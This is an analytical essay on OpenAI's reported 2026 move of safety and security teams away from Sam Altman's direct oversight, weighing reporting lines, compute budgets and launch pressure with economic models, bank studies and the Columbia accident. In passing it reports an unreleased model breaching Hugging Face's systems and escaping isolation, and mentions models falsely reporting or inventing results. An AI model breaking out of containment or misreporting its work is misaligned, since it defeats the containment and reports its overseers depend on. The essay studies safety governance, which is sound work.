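# Safety and security oversight at frontier AI labs when executives turn to fundraising and infrastructure

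## What Altman handed over in March 2026

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the company's safety and security teams, which assess whether new models are dangerous and protect them from theft. The Information, which broke the story, reported that he did so to focus on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale".

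According to Observer, which drew on The Information's reporting, OpenAI moved safety into the research organisation under chief research officer Mark Chen and security into the "scaling" division under co-founder and president Greg Brockman. (Scaling is the industry's word for improving models by training them with more computing power.) Some reposts get Chen's title wrong. SiliconSnark's *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (2026), for example, calls him "Chief Risk Officer". That is nearly the opposite job, because a chief risk officer checks the people who take risks, and Chen runs the teams that build the models.

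In the same message, Altman told staff that OpenAI had finished the initial development of its next big model, codenamed Spud, and would shut down its video app Sora, which used a lot of computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* quotes him as writing, "Things are moving faster than many of us expected." Observer reported the changes in the context of OpenAI's preparations for a stock-market listing and its plan to spend roughly $600 billion on computing by 2030, and added that Altman had cut the number of executives who report to him. Safety and security may therefore have stopped reporting directly to him as part of a general reorganization, not because anyone had singled them out.

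### The opposite turn a year earlier

Exactly a year earlier, on 24 March 2025, Altman had announced a reshuffle that seemed to move him in the opposite direction. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), he put Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, in charge of the business and its daily operations, including infrastructure. Altman told Bloomberg that he would concentrate more on "leading research and product efforts", a remark also reported in Heise's *All about global growth*. Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update* went further, describing him as shifting "solely to the technical side".

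Six weeks later Altman was more specific. OpenAI had hired Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery delivery company Instacart, to run its applications business. In a memo to staff, Altman wrote that he would increase his own focus on "Research, Compute, and Safety Systems, which will continue to report directly to me" (OpenAI, 2025; quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). That August, *The power shift inside OpenAI* (Heath, 2025) reported that Simo was expected to oversee most of the company's roughly 3,000 employees.

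Less than eleven months after that memo, compute had become his main occupation and safety was off the list.

The contrast is real but slightly less clear than it looks. The quoted passage of Altman's May 2025 memo names Safety Systems but does not mention security. The Information is our only source for the claim that he supervised security directly until March 2026. Chen also already had formal responsibility for safety, since the March 2025 announcement charged him with pushing the frontier "in capability and safety". The handover a year later gave him the safety team as well.

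### What the two teams do

A lab's safety function is the set of teams that test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour and build safeguards against them. Testers take a model before release and try to get harm out of it. Can it find a way into a protected computer network? Can it walk an amateur through growing a pathogen? They also look for conduct that nobody asked for, such as false reports about its own work. The results feed a judgement about how bad the worst realistic use would be, and engineers then train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what goes in and out of it, and monitor how people use it. Monitoring has become a large job in its own right. By November 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its models across most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*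 (2026). (A model with tools can act as well as answer: it can run code, say, or browse the web.)

The security function protects the lab's systems, secrets and model weights, and contains models under test. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model and strip out its safeguards. Security staff also attack the lab's own defences before somebody else does. OpenAI announced a "security sprint" of this kind on 2 November 2026, in which its own teams and researchers from a firm called Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its systems.

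Safety and security are getting harder to separate in practice, even if they are easy to separate on an organisation chart. To test whether a model can break into computers, a safety team needs a sealed environment that can withstand the skill being tested. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes' summary, OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. How secure the environment must be depends on how dangerous the model is, so the people who build the environment need to hear from the people who measure the danger.

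The handover put the team that measures risks under Chen and the team that contains them under Brockman. If the teams disagree and the two executives cannot settle it, the dispute presumably still goes to Altman, but one step later than before.

### Direct oversight and board oversight

Altman gave up direct oversight, which is an executive's day-to-day supervision of a team. The executive meets the head of the team, sets its priorities, budget and share of the computing power, and hears that a test went badly before anyone has written it up. Board directors, by contrast, monitor management and can question, delay or overrule it, but they meet at intervals and work mostly from material that management prepares.

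OpenAI has an unusual structure in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and can remove them. The business is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Altman runs it, and Chen and Brockman work for him there. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can halt a release. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*, which reported in September 2026 that the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano was joining the committee, described it as the body that can approve or reject the distribution of new systems.

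OpenAI has not always kept the two kinds of oversight separate. When it formed the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, alongside the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. As chief executive, he was helping to monitor his own management, and Fortune (2024) remarked that his role on the committee could draw scrutiny. He left it later that year, so the committee formally lost nothing when he stepped back from direct oversight in 2026.

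### What stayed in place

Altman also remained chief executive. He is still accountable for teams whose supervision he delegates, and he has continued to answer for their work in public. In September 2026 he told CNBC why OpenAI was holding back a new model. Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν* quotes him indirectly as saying that the model had done slightly worse on some safety evaluations, that it posed no big, frightening risk, and that the decision was more a case of excessive caution. The interview shows that Altman speaks publicly for such decisions, but not who made this one or how closely he had followed the tests.

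The release rules stayed too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its written procedure for measuring severe risks and deciding what safeguards a model needs, and nobody has reported that Altman's message changed it. OpenAI did start rewriting the framework that summer. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dates back to 2023, and it did not cite the reporting lines as a reason.

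The handover therefore left the formal powers unchanged. This is only partly reassuring, because the committee cannot stop a launch unless somebody tells it, early and clearly enough, that there is a reason to. The people best placed to know used to report to the chief executive, and since March 2026 they have reported to his deputies.

### How solid the account is

Nearly everything known about the handover comes from The Information's account of an internal message. Observer and The Decoder both credit that account, so they do not independently confirm it. Later events do support the report that Chen took over safety. When OpenAI rearranged its safety teams again in July 2026, Chen told staff whom they would report to, in a memo that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes, citing Wired. He is very unlikely to have done so if he did not oversee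 those teams. No similar evidence supports the reported move of security to Brockman.

"Relinquished direct oversight" is the reporters' phrase, and we don't know how Altman himself described what he was giving up. In The Information's opening paragraph, only the words about data centres are in quotation marks, but Observer extends the quotation to include capital and supply chains.

We also don't know how closely Altman supervised these teams before the change. Some chief executives meet with each of their direct reports every week and others rarely see them, so more oversight is lost if he had been meeting with them often. The published account doesn't specify whether budgets, staff or any authority over releases moved with the teams, or whether the board approved the change or learned of it afterwards.

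OpenAI published Altman's May 2025 memo on its website, but the March 2026 message reached the public through the press, without an explanation from the company. The closest thing to an explanation came in July, when Chen told Wired that it was important for safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development" and to have an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. He was defending the July reorganisation, so applying his reasoning to March requires some inference, and his remarks don't explain why security was put under Brockman.

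OpenAI changed its reporting lines again in July, when it merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, who reports to Chen (aidatumpoint, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to*). The number of managers between the head of safety systems and Altman seems to have risen from none in 2025 to one in March 2026 and two in July. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

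In April, within weeks of receiving security, Brockman also took over the product organisation, including the ChatGPT business. He stepped in when Simo went on medical leave, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), and kept the role when she left her post in July. In August he told the chief revenue officer that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. By November, Chen still headed research and Brockman led what was now called the "applied organization", according to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. It is unclear who oversaw security by then. No outlet had reported by December 2026 that Altman had taken either team back.

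### Delegation or retreat

The handover is not damning in itself. The chief executive of a company with thousands of employees has to delegate nearly everything. The head of an airline can leave maintenance to others, as long as she finds out quickly when the mechanics want to ground a plane. An executive who works with the safety team every day might well serve it better than a chief executive who is away raising money.

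Critics have also made the opposite complaint. In the spring of 2024 OpenAI folded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, into the wider research arm, and Holmes, writing in The Information, criticized the new structure because it appeared to put more power directly under Altman. Perhaps the real worry in both 2024 and 2026 is that whoever sits above the safety team also wants the model to ship, which would explain why critics have objected both to closeness to the chief executive and to distance from him. The disagreement over the July merger is roughly about the same thing. Chen argues, according to The Next Web, that safety staff inside research take part in decisions about a model from the start instead of being a last checkpoint before launch. His critics reply that a team placed there has less structural independence.

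A handover like this looks like ordinary management if the new supervisor has the time and authority for the job, and if bad news still reaches somebody able and willing to stop a launch. It reduces oversight if warnings now have to pass through people whose own targets would suffer from them, or if the chief executive and the directors hear of a problem too late to act. The organisation chart can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at what happened to the teams' budgets, their warnings and the launch dates after the reporting lines changed.

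## How a reporting line affects a safety team's influence

A safety team can rarely stop a launch by itself. Its members report a problem to a manager, and someone more senior decides whether to delay the launch for it. Even if the company's release rules stay the same, moving the team under a different executive may change how closely the executive in charge follows its work, how much computing power it gets, how many managers a warning has to pass through, and what the person deciding would lose by acting on it.

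### Attention

Test results are hard to judge without regular contact with the testers. Suppose testers report that a model broke into a practice network in 3 of 20 attempts. An executive who has five minutes for the report may find a 15% success rate low. One who meets the testers every week would think to ask how many tries a real attacker gets. If each try independently has a 15% chance of success, ten tries give about an 80% chance of at least one break-in.

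*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information, so a person can lose control of a decision while keeping the full right to make it.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate consider several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The superior has probability E of finding out how the projects would turn out, the subordinate has probability e, and each can raise that probability by working harder. If the superior finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because on average it beats doing nothing and she might choose something worse by herself. His favourite therefore goes ahead with probability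 (1 − E)·e, even though he has no right to decide.

As an invented example, suppose E is 0.6 and e is 0.7. The subordinate then gets his way 28% of the time. If the superior takes on other work and E drops to 0.2, he gets it 56% of the time, and probably more, because a subordinate whose proposals usually go through has more reason to prepare them. She loses much less from this if he shares her aims. If her favourite project is worth 1 to her and his is worth α, her expected payoff drops from 0.85 to 0.70 when α is 0.9, and from 0.74 to 0.48 when α is 0.5, leaving aside the value of her time.

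Urgency has a similar effect. Every week of checking uses up part of a product's useful life, so a superior checks less when that life is short, as it is for frontier models, which go out of date within months. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't check at all.

Altman kept his formal authority as chief executive in March 2026. If he now spends his week on investors and data centres, he will know less about any given safety question than he did before. The move also means that he gets safety recommendations from Chen instead of the head of safety systems. If he approves them without time to check them, Chen is in effect making the decisions.

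This theory concerns two people and a project, and nobody has tested it on an AI lab. Aghion and Tirole conceded that real authority is hard to measure. They suggested, among other things, counting how often superiors overrule subordinates and correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. No frontier lab is known to publish such a count.

### Budget and computing power

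Safety tests run on the same chips used for training, research and serving customers. A thorough test can take thousands of attempts. Testers may also want to train a copy of the model without its refusals, to see what someone who stole the model could do with it. Someone has to allocate chips to the testers, usually in the weeks before a launch, when other teams want them too.

A safety team that is short of resources usually still runs its tests, but it makes fewer attempts or gives the model poorer tools, and the results look reassuring. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time will fail every attempt in about 36% of test runs with 20 attempts, but in less than 1% of runs with 100. A small budget can therefore keep the team from finding the result that would have justified a larger one, and nobody higher in the reporting line will notice that anything is missing.

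The reporting line determines who argues for the safety team when the company divides up its computing power. A head of safety who reports to the chief executive makes the case in person, against the heads of research and product. If the head of safety reports to a chief research officer instead, the team competes for part of the research allotment, and the person dividing that allotment also needs it for the next training run. This could still work out better for the team, because a research chief with a large pool of chips can hand over a few per cent without asking anybody, while a chief executive who has to weigh the divisions' competing requests may take weeks to decide. But the team's share then depends on the research chief's goodwill, unless the company fixes it in advance.

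### The managers in between

Each manager between a tester and the chief executive decides whether to pass on a warning. If each manager passes on 80% of the warnings they receive, the chief executive hears 80% of the tester's warnings when there is one manager between them, 64% when there are two (0.8 × 0.8) and 51% when there are three.

If the head of safety systems counts as the first manager, those three cases match OpenAI's apparent reporting lines in 2025, after March 2026 and after July.

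A separate channel that works half the time, such as a direct line to a board committee, would raise the chance that a warning arrives from 51% to 76%. The warning would fail to arrive only if both routes failed, which would happen 0.49 × 0.5 of the time, or a little under 25%. Even an unreliable second route would therefore make up for most of the drop from 2025's 80% that the two extra managers caused.

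The 0.8 is invented, and the calculation assumes that every manager is equally likely to pass the warning on, that each decides independently, and that a warning arrives either whole or not at all. Real warnings also arrive late or watered down, as when "we could not rule out serious misuse" becomes "some residual risk" two levels up.

Independence is the least believable of these assumptions, because a launch date puts pressure on all the managers at once. Suppose that each manager passes on every warning in quiet months but only 60% in the weeks before a launch, and that half of all warnings fall in each period. Each manager still passes on 80% on average. About 61% of warnings get past all three managers, up from 51% under independence, but only 22% do in the weeks before a launch. A separate channel also helps more than a second attempt through the old one, because a manager who stopped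 a warning once will probably stop it again. If the second attempt had an independent 51% chance of getting through, it would help as much as the extra channel.

Some warnings should be filtered out, although the example also counts those as losses. If testers raise twenty concerns a month and only one would justify a delay, a chief executive who receives all twenty will soon stop reading them. A good manager filters out the other nineteen. An extra layer of management does harm if the manager is bad at telling which concerns matter, or has a reason not to try.

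### Two jobs, one executive

An executive who has to ship models and keep them safe may have such a reason, even with the best intentions. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what happens when one person has several tasks and an employer rewards them unequally. Its running example is a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. The teachers may well work harder, but they also move effort away from anything the test leaves out, such as curiosity or good writing.

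In a simple version of their model, an executive puts effort a into shipping and effort s into safety. The total burden of her effort is ½(a² + s²) + k·a·s, where k measures how much the two tasks interfere with each other. If k is 0, they don't interfere, and as k approaches 1, every hour spent on one makes the other much harder. She receives a reward of b₁ for each unit of shipping and b₂ for each unit of safety. These rewards can include praise, promotion and a clear conscience as well as money.

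She picks a and s to make b₁·a + b₂·s, less the cost, as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more effort on either task costs exactly what it brings in:

b₁ = a + k·s  and  b₂ = s + k·a

Solving the pair for s gives

s = (b₂ − k·b₁) / (1 − k²)

The reward for shipping has a minus sign in the formula for safety. In the table, k is fixed at 0.5 and the reward for safety at 0.8, and only the reward for shipping varies.

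| Reward for shipping (b₁) | Effort on shipping (a) | Effort on safety (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| 1.4 | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| 1.6 | 1.60 | 0 |

When b₁ rises from 1 to 1.4, the executive's effort on safety falls by two thirds, even though the reward for safety hasn't changed and her total effort has risen. She could truthfully tell the board that the company values safety as much as before. To restore her safety effort to 0.40, the company would have to raise the reward for safety from 0.8 to 1.0.

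The result depends on k. When k is 0, effort on safety stays at 0.8 however large the reward for shipping. Some safety work helps a product sell, since customers dislike a model that lies about what it has done, so k could be negative for that work. Safety work conflicts most with shipping when it needs the same people, chips and weeks as the launch.

The problem is worse because safety is harder to measure than shipping. A launch has a date, a number of users and a revenue figure, while good safety work often shows up as something that didn't happen. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that if one task is measurable and the other is not, the employer should weaken the reward for the measurable one. In the simple version above, suppose that shipping and safety are worth the same to the company, that it can measure shipping perfectly and safety not at all, and that the executive does some safety work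 for its own sake. Under their formula, the best reward for shipping is then half of what shipping is worth. In a more extreme case, where effort is fully interchangeable between the tasks and the result is worthless without the unmeasured one, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus.

They offer another remedy that matters more for an AI lab. An employer who can't reward a task can instead limit what competes with it, and they interpret much of bureaucracy as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. For example, a rule that no model ships until certain tests are complete lowers the reward for rushing without requiring anyone to put a value on safety.

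The company could also split the job. A manager who works only on safety, with the same reward of 0.8, puts in effort of 0.8, twice as much as the executive who does both, and her effort doesn't change when the reward for shipping rises. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion in a richer model with many tasks and two workers. They find that each task should have a single owner, with the hardest tasks to monitor going to one worker and the easiest to the other. The employer can then reward the measurable work strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. They warn that tasks can't always be separated. A pieceworker can always work faster by taking less care, and the employer can't assign the care to someone else. Much of AI safety is similarly hard to separate from building the model, because choices made during training help determine how the model behaves.

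Like Chen, Altman had a conflict of interest, because a chief executive has both jobs too. The move to Chen replaced one pair of rewards with another. Altman answers to the board, governments and the press if an AI model does serious harm, which should raise his b₂, but he also asks investors for money, which should raise his b₁. A research chief has less to do with investors, though his reputation depends on the models his teams produce. Press accounts of the handover don't explain how OpenAI judges either man, so we can use the model to identify what to ask about, but not to determine whether the change made the conflict worse.

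### What happened at banks

Most of the statistical evidence on where to place risk staff in an organization comes from banks. Many have a chief risk officer, who tracks overall exposure to risk, and banks differ in whom that officer reports to.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected governance data on 372 American banks for 2006, the last full year before the crisis. They then looked at the banks' share prices from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank in the sample lost 38%, and at their return on equity over 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the rest.

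The result rests on very few banks. Data on reporting lines were available for only 85 of the 372 banks, and most of those 85 were large. Seven had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. In groups this small, one or two lucky or unlucky banks could change the result substantially.

Other measures of the risk officer's standing, a seat on the executive board and a dedicated risk committee, made no clear difference to a bank's share price in the crisis. The seat did little to distinguish the best reporting arrangement from the worst, since all six officers who reported to the chief executive had one, as did five of the seven who reported to the board.

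Aebi and colleagues acknowledge the problem of cause and effect. They measured governance before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused the reporting lines. But a cautious bank may both have its risk officer report directly to the board and buy fewer bad mortgages, and they had no good way to separate the effect of the reporting line from the effect of the bank's caution.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, had a sturdier sample and a different question. They followed 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and built a yearly index of how strong each one's risk management was. The index combines six facts:

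- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. It was 4.7% across the whole sample. In the crisis years, tail risk was about 10.6% lower for a bank whose index had been one standard deviation higher beforehand. Over 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the method. For a typical bank, that would lower the average loss on these days from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a useful but modest improvement.

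The larger estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, so a permanently cautious culture can't explain it. A change in culture still could, if a bank alarmed by recent events both hires a powerful risk officer and sells its riskiest assets. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that such changes could not explain the whole effect, but acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate. They also found that banks with heavy losses in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk management than other banks in the following years and did not strengthen it any faster, which suggests that even heavy losses may not change a company's attitude to risk.

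Neither study tested OpenAI's change, which moved safety from reporting to the chief executive to reporting to a deputy. Ellul and Yerramilli's index does not include reporting lines, and the most important evidence in the other study, from 13 banks, compares reporting to the board with reporting to the chief executive. Read literally, the second study's result counts against OpenAI's old arrangement, since banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive did worst. It supports a direct line to the board more than a return to reporting to Altman.

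There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to AI labs. Banks lose small amounts of money every day, so their risk officers get constant feedback, while a lab might go for years without a catastrophe and learn little from that about how near it came. The studies measure losses to shareholders, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. A bank's risk officer also mainly monitors risks that others take, under what bankers call the three lines of defence, whereas an AI safety team often builds the safeguards that it tests. Ellul and Yerramilli also raise the possibility that a company may appoint risk managers to satisfy its supervisors and give them no real power, and this probably applies to labs too. In their data, the officers' pay and rank help show whether they have real power. The equivalents at a lab would be the safety team's share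 of computing power and the seniority of its head.

### The loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch sixteen days earlier and damaged the left wing. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA's organisation had contributed as much to the accident as the foam.

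NASA had promised to launch an important part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Foam had struck shuttles many times without disaster, and managers had come to think of it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia accident investigators thought the deadline might already have begun to influence decisions, including the decision not to classify a serious foam strike on an October 2002 flight as a problem NASA had to resolve before flying again.

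While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of its wing. Each time, managers stopped the request, partly because they cared about whether it had come through the proper channel. Normally the shuttle had to be proven safe, but the managers were in effect asking the engineers to prove it was unsafe, which they couldn't do without the pictures. An executive puts a safety team in the same position by asking it to prove that a model is dangerous after giving it too few chips to find out.

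The shuttle programme also paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check it. The investigators concluded that this arrangement could let cost and schedule influence safety discussions without anybody intending it. They recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, have sole power to grant exceptions to them, and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. The investigators also wanted headquarters to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety organisation.

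Because the investigators had the emails and the minutes, this is strong evidence about how warnings get lost, but it is weaker evidence about how often a given structure fails. NASA flew 87 missions between the loss of Challenger in 1986 and the loss of Columbia, and an investigation of any of them might also have found a tight schedule and a safety office that lacked independence. Much the same is true of Boeing's 737 MAX, where critics also blame commercial pressure.

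The mechanism applies fairly well to AI labs, which also work to launch dates and get used to anomalies that have done no harm so far. The remedy, an independent technical authority, applies less well. NASA's authority would have had decades of engineering standards to enforce. There is no agreed standard for how much deception in a model is acceptable, so a lab's authority would have to write many of its own rules and persuade others to accept them. A lab does have one advantage over NASA, because it can release a model to a few customers first and withdraw it if something goes wrong, provided it hasn't published the weights.

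### The case for delegation

A chief executive is in many ways a poor supervisor for a safety team. They may have only an hour a week for it. They probably can't tell a good evaluation from a weak one, and they find it awkward to disagree with a head of research who understands the model far better. An executive with technical knowledge and more time will ask better questions.

Aghion and Tirole formalise this argument. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, since his findings may make no difference. If E is again 0.6 and the boss's favourite project is worth half as much to the subordinate as his own, extra effort that is certain to uncover the facts is worth 0.4 to him when she can overrule him and 0.7 when she can't. He therefore investigates harder when she delegates the decision. They also find that a well-run organisation will give its managers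 slightly more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere.

Delegation can also encourage people to share information. In the model, a subordinate tells a powerful superior what he knows only if he trusts the superior's aims enough. Otherwise he keeps quiet, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. A head of safety who believes the chief executive will ship regardless may tell him as little as possible and try to fix problems quietly, which she would not need to do with a supervisor she trusts.

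How far this applies depends on what a safety team is for. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with the ordinary problem of monitoring, in which everyone knows beforehand what misconduct looks like and closer supervision reduces it. Discovering a danger nobody has thought of takes initiative, which close supervision discourages. Making sure no one skips the agreed tests in the week before a launch is monitoring, and a strict boss helps with that. Safety teams do both, so a lab could sensibly delegate the research and keep the checks near the top.

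They also expect a superior to keep decisions that affect the whole organisation, as companies usually keep long-term investment at headquarters, and to delegate decisions where she lacks experience and the subordinate's initiative matters most. By this reasoning, executives would keep the decision to release a powerful model but delegate decisions about how to test it.

### Inside research or outside it

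A chief executive who delegates safety has to choose between putting the team inside research and giving it a separate reporting line. The best argument for putting it inside research is that testers can find problems earlier. A tester who sees an early version of a model invent results can ask the engineers to change the training data that week. If she first sees the model after training has finished, she can add filters, ask for more training or ask for a delay, all of which cost more.

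The delay changes what a reasonable executive will do. Suppose a flaw would cause 6 units of harm. In March, fixing it would mean a loss of 2 units, so the company fixes it. By June, fixing it would mean missing a launch, a loss of 10, and the same executive, given the same warning, will ship the flaw. This is why Chen's argument for integrating safety with model development is a serious one, whatever one thinks of his reorganisation. Staff who work beside the engineers also learn things that never reach a report, such as which results the engineers doubt.

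However, a team inside research depends on the research chief for promotions, chips and permission to publish, and may come to share his view of what counts as a minor problem. Colleagues who have spent a year getting a model to work may be reluctant to declare it unfit, and could set the test slightly too easy without being dishonest. A separate team can more easily risk being unpopular. Directors and outsiders also have more reason to believe its results, which is useful even if an integrated team would have reached the same conclusion.

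The two sides are partly talking about different work. Being inside research helps a great deal with building safeguards, and the conflict of interest does little harm there because the research chief also wants a model that behaves well. The conflict is a much bigger problem when judging whether the safeguards are good enough. A lab could therefore leave the builders in research and have the assessors report separately to the chief executive or the board, with their own computing budget. This would roughly follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give each task one owner, but it would lose some of the intended benefits of integration, because the assessors would see the model later and understand it less well. They would also still need the research team to hand over early versions, open the logs and explain odd results, so a research chief could weaken their review without overruling it,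 simply by always being too busy to answer.

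## How fundraising and data-centre spending press on safety decisions

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a larger reward for shipping draws an executive's effort away from safety. At a frontier lab, that reward depends heavily on spending plans, because the lab has to earn or raise the money for its data centres, and both are easier with a new AI model to sell.

### OpenAI's plans and its cash

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it planned to spend $600 billion on computing power up to 2030. The figure rose to about $750 billion in later reports and $856 billion in a July investor presentation, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* reported that OpenAI projected it would spend $278 billion more than it took in from 2026 to 2030. Investors or lenders have to supply the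 difference.

Stan notes that the projected burn had improved even though the compute bill had grown, so OpenAI was presumably counting on much higher revenue. Shilov (2026) puts the expected increase at tenfold in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. If the $856 billion compute bill and the $278 billion burn cover the same five years, OpenAI needs at least $578 billion from customers, or about $116 billion a year, plus enough to cover its staff. It expects to take in about $35 billion in 2026, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026).

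People familiar with OpenAI's finances expect it to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it once projected, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about this, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

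Investors have been less eager than OpenAI hoped. In March it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it sought another $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, then cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when too few investors were interested. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives these revised terms without naming a source. It also reports that OpenAI now expects to list its shares in the first half of 2027. Reports conflict on how much OpenAI has raised so far in this round. NTV reports $11 billion, citing The Information, while Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports $15 billion, citing CNBC's sources.

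Most of these numbers therefore come from unnamed people or from documents that OpenAI meant for investors. The listing plan is better sourced, because OpenAI itself confirmed in June that it had filed the papers (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Brockman, however, has said only that OpenAI will go public "when we feel is the right time" (quoted by Ryan in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*).

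### What a delay costs

Spread evenly over five years, OpenAI's planned spending of $856 billion would average about $14 billion a month. Actual spending will probably start lower and grow towards 2030, because data centres take time to build. The plan is also not a binding contract, so OpenAI can still cut whatever it hasn't signed for. At the end of November, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, or a little over $4 billion a month. At these rates, a three-month delay to a release would span about $43 billion of planned spending and $12.5 billion of revenue.

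The delay itself would cost much less than $43 billion, because customers would keep paying for the older models. OpenAI's revenue in the autumn gives a rough idea of the cost. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had stalled nearly 20% below the company's internal target, a gap of about $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. A delay that caused the same gap would cost around $3 billion over three months, plus any effect on investors' confidence.

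OpenAI shelved a release planned for October after disappointing safety tests, and its revenue then stayed flat through October and November. According to NTV, the Journal attributed the slowdown largely to weak demand for GPT-6.2, the newest model OpenAI had released, but the delayed launch may also have contributed.

Delaying a release costs a lab more when its models have a short commercial life. Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that models less than six months old had brought in more than 80% of its latest quarterly revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Suppose testing takes six weeks and a rival overtakes the model on a fixed date. The tests use up 8% of the model's time on sale if it would otherwise have had eighteen months, but 25% if it would have had six. The same tests then cost three times as much relative to what the model can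 earn, even if everyone at the lab cares about safety as much as before.

### From investors to staff

On 3 December, the day the Journal reported the shortfall, Brockman sent staff a memo about priorities. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Brockman replaced weekly users with "time-discounted revenue" as the company's main measure. He asked staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it and to plan around six months instead of two years. He explained that a public company would face more scrutiny of its business metrics.

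Time discounting gives more weight to revenue that arrives sooner. At a hypothetical discount rate of 40% a year, a dollar due in two years is worth 51 cents today. Safety work scores poorly on this measure when its main benefit is preventing an accident some years away. It scores better when a customer won't sign until the work is finished, and large companies may well insist on that. Brockman made exceptions for some long-term bets, of which Constantin mentions drug development and keeping up at the frontier of reasoning models.

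He also wrote that the more efficiently OpenAI used its chips, the more of them it could put to "revenue-generating purposes", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026). Chips used to test whether a model can be made to misbehave earn nothing during the test. A manager arguing against a request for such testing could therefore cite a figure for lost revenue, although his remark does not call for refusing these requests.

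In the memo, Brockman also promised to "thread safety and security through everything we do" and told staff to resist commercial pressures that got in the way of the mission. These broad commitments are harder to measure than a revenue target, which is the imbalance Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about. Brockman reportedly took over security in March. If he still oversees it, the executive who set the revenue target also decides how hard to argue for a delay on security grounds.

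### Anthropic's bills

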